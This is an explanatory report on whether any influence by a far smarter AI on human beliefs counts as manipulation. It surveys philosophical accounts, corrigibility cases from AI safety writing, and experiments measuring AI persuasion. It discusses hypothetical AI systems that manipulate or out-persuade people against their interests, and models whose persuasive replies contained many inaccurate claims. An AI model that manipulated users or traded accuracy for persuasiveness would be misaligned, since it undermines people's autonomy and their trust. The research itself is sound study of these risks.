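# Whether any influence by a vastly smarter mind on human beliefs counts as manipulation

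## What is manipulation, and how does it differ from persuasion?

Manipulation is influencing what people believe, feel or do without forcing them and without simply giving them good reasons. Salespeople, politicians, parents and lovers all do it. Most people can easily name examples, but philosophers still have no agreed definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, dates the first philosophical papers on the word's meaning to the 1970s.

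A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at reasoning and at predicting how people will respond. If it talked to people, it would change some of their beliefs. Whether it could ever do that without manipulating them depends partly on how we define manipulation.

### Irving and Tonya

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026) starts with an example. Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. He has given her his reasons without changing her mind, and he is not willing to use force. He could still charm her until she wants to please him, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty about preferring Y, or nag her. He could also tell her that her friends will scorn her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Each of these could reasonably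 be called manipulation, depending on the details. If Y is seriously immoral, for example, making Tonya feel guilty about wanting to do it may not be manipulative.

Irving has already tried rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence for them to weigh. He has ruled out coercion, which means making the consequences of refusing so bad that no one could reasonably expect the other person to refuse. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation corrupts the way the person decides among them.

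Deception overlaps with manipulation, but probably neither is a kind of the other. Nagging can be manipulative without deceiving anyone. So can a trick Cohen describes for jumping the queue at a photocopier. Research found that people who asked to go first "because I have to make some copies" did as well as people who said they were in a rush. The request is true, and it works because it is phrased like a reason. Cohen also gives an example of a lie that he doesn't consider manipulation. A grumpy man on a street corner knows the way to the market but tells a passer-by "No clue!" because he can't face a conversation. Cohen argues that this isn't manipulation because the man needs no insight into the passer-by's mind and has no plan for him beyond getting rid of him. Noggle would disagree, because he treats lying as one kind of manipulation.

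Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that works against, or around, a person's ability to respond to reasons. Without that last condition, smiling at a shop clerk would count as manipulation. Most of the philosophical dispute is about how to define the condition precisely.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, separates psychological from situational manipulation, using a 1978 case by the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man asks a psychiatric clinic for a bed, and the admitting officer turns him down. He climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him in, and the clinic now has to take him. He manipulated the police psychologically, by changing what they believed. His manipulation of the officer was situational, because the officer was not fooled but had no other choice. This report is about influence on beliefs, so the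 psychological kind is the relevant one.

### Going around reason

The most popular idea is that manipulators bypass or subvert their target's reasoning. Subliminal advertising, as people commonly imagine it, is the cleanest example: a message flashes by too fast to notice, and the viewer goes off to buy a Coke without having deliberated about anything. (Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well.)

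It is unclear how literally to take "bypass". On a strict reading, none of Irving's tactics bypass Tonya's reason, because she goes on deliberating under all of them. A loose reading, which counts any non-rational influence, includes far too much. It would cover dressing up for a job interview, patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder, and health campaigns that print graphic pictures of what smoking does, even when the pictures tell smokers nothing new. Cohen extends the objection to language itself. The same words, "Go on, do as you said!", can be a command, a plea or a sneer depending on how the speaker performs them, and listeners don't assess that performance as an argument. If this counted as bypassing reason, all of language would be manipulation. Cohen takes this as a reductio of the loose reading, and the argument seems to succeed.

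The philosopher Moti Gorin uses an example to show a different problem with the "subvert" half. Jacques believes in God, and he believes that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against theism he can find. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Nothing went wrong with Jacques's reasoning, yet Gorin and Cohen both say that James manipulated him. They base this entirely on James's ulterior motive, so anyone who doubts that manipulation depends on intent can reject their verdict.

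"Going around reason" can also mean that the target doesn't notice the influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2018) calls manipulation "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds the condition that the target isn't consciously aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the doctor gives a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, and presumably few of them would attribute their choice to the wording. It also fits gaslighting, which depends on the victim not seeing what is going on.

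The idea that manipulation is hidden influence fits nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure badly, because these are easy to notice and still work. Some philosophers therefore argue that the intention behind the influence is hidden, rather than the influence itself. Radim Bělohrad, for instance, holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. That is true of Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who poses as a friend while he arranges Othello's ruin. But a teenager nagging for a new phone is open about what they want.

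### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation by the manipulator's aim rather than the method used. He describes belief, desire and emotion as three psychological "levers", each with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Noggle argues that to manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting.

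The model case of manipulation is Iago, who gets Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of his wife's infidelity and then exploits the jealousy that follows. The account also covers less dramatic behavior, such as sulking. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He wants her to give his preference more weight than she should, but he isn't trying to give her a false belief, since she already knows what he wants.

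A strength of this account is that the same technique can count as manipulation in one case and not in another. On Noggle's view, describing starving children in vivid detail is not manipulative if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering the weight it deserves, but it is if the speaker plays on the listener's feelings as a distraction. A difficulty is deciding whose ideals count. Noggle uses the influencer's own, so a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate, since he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and replies that the man is guilty of something else, possibly something worse. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which stirring up the fear is manipulative if the fear is in fact unwarranted. Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Her own definition keeps the idea that the target falls short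 of ideals, and adds that the target does so in ways that typically don't serve the target's self-interest.

In 1995, Claudia Mills gave a narrower definition, on which a manipulator offers bad reasons as if they were good ones, knowing that they are bad. Noggle objected that this leaves out manipulators who don't use reasons at all, such as a tempter. Mills's most quoted remark, that manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", holds up better than her definition. She concluded that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, or better. Gorin's example suggests that the remark also applies to good reasons, since James uses good, or at least powerful, arguments as levers.

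Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, collects cases that the trickery view seems to miss. Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. Carola need not end up with any false belief or misplaced emotion. In another case, a politician who privately cares nothing for the environment wins an election by giving good arguments for protecting it. The voters have done nothing wrong in accepting good arguments for a true conclusion. Klenk counts both as manipulation because the influencer is careless about whether the influence reveals reasons to the other person. Carola's case is more convincing, since many people would call the politician a hypocrite but not a manipulator.

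Mark's treatment of Carola looks more like pressure. In 1986 the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient could refuse, and isn't convinced that taking the drug is best, but gives in to keep the relationship pleasant. This suggests a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion exerting none, coercion exerting the most, and manipulation in between.

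The scale is unreliable. Cohen imagines a gang member who demands someone's shoes and threatens a beating, and then a bored rich man who likes toying with people and offers a million dollars for the same shoes. The offer may be far harder to resist, but people call the threat coercion, while the offer is at most manipulative. Many manipulators also apply no pressure at all, like someone who mentions a favored option first because people tend to pick the first one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most writers in this camp meant only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

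In 1978 Rudinow proposed something close to the view that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. That definition covers the cases but doesn't explain why a single word applies to both. Noggle tries to explain this in his 2025 book with the Mistake Account, which he takes up again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). On this account, manipulators work by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, as when Iago deceives Othello. Pressure produces a choice against the person's own better judgment (an akratic choice), as when Tonya gives in to nagging while still thinking that another plan is better.

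Cohen's reply to an earlier version of this idea borrows a case from Barnhill. Two parents are arguing about whether to go camping. One calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The other parent now judges, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. That parent knows they have been pressured into agreeing, but hasn't made a mistake. Noggle could answer that this is situational manipulation, since the first parent changed what was at stake without interfering with the other's judgment. That may be right, though Cohen thinks the line between influencing people and influencing their circumstances is too blurry to rely on heavily.

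Massimo Renzo's account, also from 2025, starts from the idea that manipulators depend on their target's ability to reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Renzo's manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. He leaves her capacity to reason intact and uses it for his own ends. This seems to describe Irving's false warning to Tonya that her friends will reject her well, since the warning works only because she cares about her friends and can draw the obvious conclusion.

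The encyclopedia objects that philosophers recognize many kinds of reasons (objective, subjective, moral, prudential and more), and the account is hard to test until someone picks one. Another of Cohen's cases is a problem for the account whichever kind one picks. A shrewd beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, and only then approaches the father, whose hand is already in his pocket and whose children are watching. The father gives, in line with his own values. Cohen designed the case as an objection to Noggle, but it applies here too, because it's hard to say which of the father's efforts to respond to reasons the beggar interfered with. One could reply that the beggar didn't manipulate anyone, and perhaps just picked a good moment to ask.

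### A concept that comes in degrees

Cohen's own explanation for cases like the beggar is that "manipulation" has no strict definition, so some cases will sit near the edge. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats it as a cluster concept, held together by overlapping criteria, none of which is necessary. He lists ten:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
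- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little people would expect influence of that sort in the setting

The more of these criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to the prototype of manipulation. Iago meets nearly all of them, the beggar meets several, and the grumpy man on the corner meets hardly any.

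Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that people call an influence manipulation when they see it as operating a person like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". The word "manipulation" comes from the Latin for "hand", and people used it for handling machinery and broken bones before they used it for influencing each other. Noggle and Mills also use the image of levers. Cohen adds that ordinary talk mixes argument and non-argumentative influence so thoroughly that checking for the second can't reveal manipulation. Features of an interaction change gradually, and at some point an observer starts to see one person as operating the other.

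This would explain why fifty years of definitions have kept running into counterexamples. But if perception determines which combinations of criteria count, two people who perceive a case differently have no formula for resolving the disagreement, and Cohen grants that some of this disagreement is legitimate. Others do without an exact definition. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often enough to find the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether that feature is objectionable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wants a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition will do for that purpose.

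### When manipulation is wrong

Defining manipulation is different from explaining when and why it is wrong. Few philosophers do both at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, the way "murder" means wrongful homicide. Allen Wood objects to such a definition because he thinks a moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give people grounds for condemning it. If manipulation is wrong by definition, we have to decide whether an influence is wrong before we can call it manipulation, so calling it manipulation cannot help us decide.

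Manipulation sometimes seems justified. Suppose an FBI interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's guilt until she reveals where in a city she hid a bomb. He has manipulated her, but hardly anyone would say that he should have let the bomb go off. On Marcia Baron's view, manipulation is presumptively wrong, but the presumption can fail altogether, as with a feint in a game, or be outweighed, as with the bomb. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and denies that manipulation is inherently bad, because so much of it serves as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past awkwardness. But he counts even a forced "Good morning!" to a grouchy landlord as manipulation, so part of his disagreement with Baron may be about what the word means.

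The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against combining a broad definition of manipulation, which covers every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, with the claim that manipulation is always wrong. Together they imply that nobody may ever influence anyone except by rational persuasion, which few people would accept.

An influence can also be manipulative when its results are good. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She is better off, and he has helped her stick to her own decision. Most people would probably forgive him, but it still seems that he manipulated her and that it would have been better to find another way. Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people toward better options. Showing that a nudge benefits people likewise doesn't settle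 whether it manipulates them.

Cohen has a milder case, in which Michael tells Rachel to stop job-hunting and enroll in a master's program because that is excellent advice for her. He plans to do the same himself, but Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps a straight face and a flat voice to stop her from guessing his plans. Cohen calls this manipulation, although it involves no bad reason or selfish motive. Noggle's 1996 view suggests that it isn't, since Michael is moving Rachel toward what he takes to be the right judgment.

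Renzo argues that a manipulator who serves someone's own goals still wrongs her. In Renzo's view, the manipulator makes her happiness his end but imposes that end on her, and he does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her goals.

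## Why might all influence by a vastly smarter mind be manipulation?

Philosophers developed these accounts by thinking about people like Irving and Tonya, who are about equally smart. Irving often misjudges what will influence Tonya, and she can often tell what he is trying to do. A superintelligence would misjudge her much less often, and she might have no idea why it chose its words. One could therefore argue that it couldn't talk to her without manipulating her.

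### The argument

Suppose someone asks a superintelligence a question.

1. The superintelligence can foresee how each answer it might give would change what the listener believes.
2. It has to give one of those answers, and saying nothing counts as an answer.
3. No answer is neutral. Each would leave the listener with somewhat different beliefs.
4. The listener can't see how the choice of answer works on them.
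5. So the superintelligence, and not the listener, settles what the listener ends up believing.
6. Settling someone's beliefs in this way is manipulation.
7. So whatever a superintelligence tells people, it manipulates them.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises, and step 5 should follow from them. Step 6 adds a premise about what manipulation is, which is easy to overlook because "settling what someone believes" already sounds sinister.

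Step 1 depends partly on how well AI systems can predict and change people's beliefs. Researchers can measure this in today's systems, but they can only reason about future ones by analogy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to do something against the child's interest. It suggests the advantage could come from greater knowledge, better reasoning, stronger skills of psychological manipulation and a willingness to ignore ethical limits. A superintelligence might also find methods that people have no defenses against, much as AI systems found Go strategies that the best players hadn't imagined.

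The comparison makes it plausible that a superintelligence could talk people into a great deal, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would manipulate them every time it spoke. Adults also use their greater knowledge and reasoning to teach children to read and to warn them about traffic. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI that pursues its own goals at people's expense, so their comparison supports step 1 but not step 6.

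Step 2 seems hard to deny, but it doesn't explain why the superintelligence chooses one answer over another. It might pick an explanation because it is the clearest, and merely know that it will also be convincing. This difference matters only if manipulation depends on what the AI is trying to do.

Step 3, on framing and selective disclosure, raises the question of whether true statements can manipulate. A doctor can give a patient both the survival rate and the fatality rate, but one of them has to come first. Some defenders of nudges infer that deliberate framing isn't manipulative, since some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the case of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't excuse him when he uses it as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

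That reply works, but it leaves open whether a speaker who chose a framing on purpose was being manipulative. If Jones has to bump someone and leans toward the passenger who is holding a rail, he has also chosen whom to bump, and he has done nothing wrong.

Step 4 is probably true of most people who would talk to a superintelligence. This matters less if people can have good reasons to believe what they cannot check, as patients sometimes seem to when they trust a doctor. Step 5 is more doubtful. A teacher may know for certain that a pupil will accept a proof, but it would be odd to say that the teacher, not the pupil, decided whether to accept it. So the argument depends on whether knowing how someone will respond makes speaking to them a form of control.

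### The valet and the charity adviser

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives two cases that illustrate steps 2 and 3. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to help people while leaving them informed, in control and able to correct it. Armstrong doubts that an AI could be very corrigible without first working out what people really value.

In the first case, an aging billionaire is writing his will and has to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks his valet for the family photo albums to look through while he decides, but he won't have time to see every picture. If the valet puts good or bad photographs of one grandnephew on top, that will skew what the billionaire remembers and perhaps who gets the money. Armstrong calls this clearly manipulative. A representative selection would be much better. Better still, the valet could ask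 the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on, and then bring a representative selection of the relevant photographs.

In Armstrong's harder version of the case, the billionaire says he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery. The billionaire would admit this if gently coaxed, and the valet could then openly choose photographs that show both kindness and flattery. Should the valet coax him? If not, should the selection reflect his taste for flattery anyway? What if he would admit the truth only in response to conversational tricks that most people would call very manipulative?

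In another version the billionaire is going senile. He wants to decide as he would have decided in his prime, but he underestimates how senile he is and has a flattering picture of his younger self. A valet who wants to keep him in control has to decide whether that means the man he is now, the man he was or the man he thinks he was.

In the second case, the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks for someone to teach him and then help him choose. Armstrong thinks this adviser has "almost unlimited power". The adviser could steer him toward effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with the available money), focus him on administrative costs, or appeal to his emotions. The adviser could also emphasize or downplay his loyalty to his own group, or dwell on health, animals or economic development.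 All of these approaches fit the values he already has.

I find it natural to think of the second case as much harder, because a representative selection is no longer any help.

The billionaire has no settled criteria for the adviser to represent. The adviser also shapes the values he will later use to judge its advice, so his approval afterwards would prove little.

Neither case needs a superintelligence. Human valets and advisers face the same choices, and few people would call every adviser a manipulator. Anyone who applies the argument to a superintelligence but not to a schoolteacher has to explain what the extra intelligence changes. The most likely answer is reliability. A human adviser appeals to emotion and hopes it works, while a superintelligence might know which charity each approach would lead the person to choose.

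### Why banning crude methods may not help

Armstrong argues that forbidding certain methods of persuasion is pointless if an AI can lead people to the same beliefs by subtler and more agreeable means. He agrees that methods such as tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information are clearly out of bounds, and he thinks an AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid them. But if it could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable one-hour conversation, it would have no use for threats, and banning them would not change what people ended up believing.

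Armstrong concludes that in this situation "there's no such thing as corrigible behaviour", and treats this as equivalent to saying that no list of incorrigible behaviors could be complete. The two don't seem equivalent, because some behavior could be corrigible even if we couldn't list every incorrigible one, just as bread is safe to eat although nobody has a complete list of poisons. His example does show that we couldn't tell from the pleasant manner of a conversation whether the AI was manipulating someone.

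The example also assumes a lot, since "anyone of anything" includes falsehoods that the listener has good evidence against. If gentle conversation worked much better for true conclusions than for false ones, banning the crude methods would achieve a good deal, because they work equally well for both.

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, describes a case in which an AI uses no bad methods. The AI tells its user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, the user should probably value something they currently don't. It offers to go through the most important arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight. It also works hard to make the arguments easy to understand, which happens to make them very convincing. The user can ask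 many questions, get an honest answer to each, notice nothing wrong and still end up with the wrong value. Wei Dai adds that the same could happen with a factual belief.

This is a better case than the one-hour conversation because it requires only an AI that explains things well and is wrong about something its user can't check, not one that can convince anyone of anything. But it is unclear whether the AI has manipulated anyone. A sincere teacher with a mistaken theory also misleads pupils, and people usually call that an error rather than manipulation.

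Armstrong concludes that we have to judge an AI by what it leads people to believe and value, which requires knowing what they ought to believe and value. Paul Christiano, whose idea of corrigibility Armstrong was criticizing, replied that we can instead ask what the AI is trying to achieve.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that any influence by a vastly smarter mind on human beliefs is manipulation. A weaker claim is that some of this influence may be legitimate, as education is, but that no objective, usable rule separates it from manipulation.

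The lack of a sharp line between manipulation and other influence doesn't imply that all influence is manipulation. Nobody can name the minute when evening turns into night, but noon is still daytime. Cohen's account of manipulation likewise has clear cases despite a blurry boundary.

The strong claim also has the awkward consequence that a superintelligence would manipulate people whatever it did, even if it refused to speak, since step 2 counts silence as an answer. The word "manipulation" would no longer distinguish an AI that explains a patient's test results from one that lies about them. We would still care about that difference and would need another word for it.

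Most of what these writers say supports only the weak claim. Armstrong thinks a representative selection of photographs is much better than a slanted one, which would make little sense if both were equally manipulative. Wei Dai asks for an AI that is as competent at philosophy as it is at persuasion, and presumably wants people to listen to it. Armstrong comes closest to the strong claim near the end of *The limits of corrigibility*, where he proposes partial safeguards, such as making an AI indifferent to certain ways of influencing people. He writes that these would, at best, turn its manipulation of people into a random walk instead of a process with a goal. So he is willing to call even aimless influence manipulation. It wouldn't count as manipulation under most philosophers' accounts, which require the manipulator to be aiming at something.

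Steven Byrnes (2026) makes the most thorough case for the weak claim in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He works on AI whose motivations would loosely resemble human ones, and he wanted a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into it. He reviewed the existing proposals and found none precise enough.

Max Harms proposed in 2024 to compare a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and to penalize the AI for any difference. Harms admitted that he didn't know how to separate good changes from bad ones, and that his rule would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the rule is worse than Harms acknowledged, because plain facts can change what a person wants, though he later added that this may be an overstatement.

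Under Abram Demski's idea of "Vingean agency," something counts as an agent when an observer can predict what it will achieve but not how. This doesn't help either, because a person whom an AI had brainwashed into loving paperclips would still pass the test if they pursued paperclips cleverly.

A third proposal is to build an AI that gives people relevant information without caring what they conclude. Byrnes finds this appealing, but he doubts that such an AI could explain anything new and counterintuitive. A good explainer notices where people are confused and works out how to clear up the confusion, which means caring about what they end up believing. If he is right, we can't answer the argument by asking for an AI that doesn't try to influence our beliefs.

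Byrnes also observes that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. He traces the distinction to confused intuitions about free will, and his current guess is that no definition of manipulation will be useful for designing AI. One respondent to his essay argues that a mind has to split hard problems into parts to solve them, and that it would get nowhere if the process working on one part kept taking over the others. On this view, any working mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and perhaps people could copy it. The respondent concedes that this argument doesn't show what the solution is. Byrnes answers that human minds don't consist of separate modules, and that people manage by keeping the larger goal in mind.

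### What each account says about a sound argument

Step 6 depends on what manipulation is, so we can test it against the accounts of manipulation that philosophers have proposed. Suppose a superintelligence gives someone a sound argument, one with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and the listener understands all of it. The superintelligence knew that this argument would convince them, and it passed over other sound arguments that would have failed.

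In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) gives an account designed for AI rather than for people, and argues that AI should meet stricter standards than people do. He calls an AI's statement manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Semi-ideal conditions are better than ordinary ones for gathering information and reflecting, but still within human limits.

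The table starts with the accounts that favor the strong claim most.

| Account | Is the sound argument manipulation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence: Susser and colleagues | Probably yes | The listener sees the argument but not how the superintelligence selected it, and couldn't easily find out. |
| Operating a person like a machine: Cohen | Leans toward yes | The superintelligence predicts the listener's response and picks the input that produces it. |
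| Failing to track reasons: Gorin | Depends | It is manipulation if the superintelligence used the argument only because it works. |
| Carelessness about reasons: Klenk | Depends | It is manipulation if the superintelligence doesn't care whether the argument reveals reasons to the listener. |
| Too much influence: Baron | Depends | One argument is fine, but constant steering of someone's conduct may not be. |
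| Semi-ideal conditions: Tarsney | Usually no | With more information and reflection, the listener would probably still accept the conclusion. |
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | No | The listener thinks the argument through. |
| Interfering with reasons: Renzo | No | The argument helps the listener respond to reasons. |
| Pressure: Faden, Beauchamp and King | No | The listener pays no price for disagreeing. |
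| Trickery and mistakes: Noggle, Mills, Barnhill | No | The reasons are good, the new belief is true and the listener makes no mistake. |

The hidden-influence account supports the strong claim because it applies to how an argument was selected as well as to the argument itself. But it seems to cover too much, since a teacher who knows which of two proofs will convince a pupil, and uses that one, also makes a selection the pupil doesn't notice. One could reply that the pupil could easily find out by asking. But a superintelligence could volunteer the same information by telling the listener that it chose this argument because it expected the argument to work. A defender of the strong claim will say that it chose those words for their effect too. That is true, but the influence is no longer hidden in the way the account requires, so the defender would need another account of what is wrong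 with it.

Cohen's image of operating a machine also fits a superintelligence that tests thousands of phrasings against a model of the listener. Someone who could watch the testing might see the superintelligence as working a set of controls, even though the conversation alone would look like one party reasoning with another. The case meets some of Cohen's criteria for manipulation, such as getting into the target's head and lack of transparency, but it doesn't exploit a weakness or bypass the listener's reason. Cohen also treats manipulation as a matter of degree, so his account can't count everything a superintelligence says as equally manipulative, and telling someone the time would still be near the harmless end.

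For Gorin, Klenk and Baron, whether influence is manipulative depends more on the influencer than on the message. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even when the target reasons well. By this definition, a superintelligence that gives a good argument is still manipulating if it would have used a fallacy had that worked better. Another could say the same words without manipulating if it would have stayed silent without a good argument. Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, the habit of trying too hard or in the wrong ways to influence what others do. The opposite vice is holding back, as when someone lets a drunk friend drive home, so a superintelligence could also go wrong by saying too little. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who keeps pressing unwanted rational arguments on someone also tries too hard,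 without manipulating them.

The trickery accounts give the strong claim the least support, because a sound argument doesn't leave the listener with a faulty mental state. They are less clear about Wei Dai's honest but biased AI, which leads its user to a wrong conclusion. This isn't manipulation by Noggle's 1996 standard, because the AI is trying to lead the user to what it believes is true, but it could be by Hanna's objective standard, because the user's belief is in fact faulty. The user is wrong whichever standard applies, so someone who sides with Noggle still has reason to worry about this AI.

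## How well can AI systems change and predict people's beliefs today?

The argument's first step depends on a superintelligence being able to foresee how each possible answer would change a listener's beliefs. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments on how much AI systems can change people's beliefs, but they have done much less work on how well the systems can predict those changes.

### AI against champion debaters

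Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people and AI systems argue for British policy proposals in text conversations lasting about fourteen minutes. Participants rated a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Across four experiments, one of them on donations, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations.

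The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
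|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

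Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance, and AI stayed about four points ahead.

The last experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

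Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Armstrong imagined an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour. These systems had 15 minutes and failed to persuade about half of the people who disagreed with them. They still did better than champion debaters, but they are far from being able to determine what someone believes.

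### More claims, not better ones

AI's lead over coached debaters seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and the factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

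At equal length, these models were no more persuasive than well-prepared people. The argument is about a mind that finds exactly the right words, but the experiments mostly measured the ability to produce a lot of words quickly.

The same pattern appeared in a larger set of experiments from 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Of the instructions they gave the models on how to persuade, the one to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction in turn worked better than moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's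 experiences.

Personal tailoring made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also trained the models on details such as age and party. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will persuade people by finding each person's weak spot, although a better model might make more use of the same information.

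Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

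The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They suspect that the models were inaccurate because they packed in so many claims. But listeners didn't reliably notice the inaccuracy. In the 2026 experiments, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

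Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give three possible reasons why AI persuades more when it makes more claims. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two look like ordinary responses to reasons, at least when the claims are true. The third is closer to the photocopier trick, where a request worked because it was phrased like a reason. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the finding that AI persuades with information doesn't yet show that it persuades rationally rather than by manipulation.

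### Conspiracy theories and evidence

Conspiracy theories are a useful test because many psychologists thought evidence couldn't change the minds of people who believe in them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

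In *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers ran eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people to find out what made it persuasive. The conversation worked about as well when the AI kept its explanations short, when people knew it was meant to change their minds, and when it offered facts without trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using counterevidence.

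It doesn't seem to matter much who people think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The conversations lowered confidence in conspiracy theories equally in both groups, by about 10 points out of 100.

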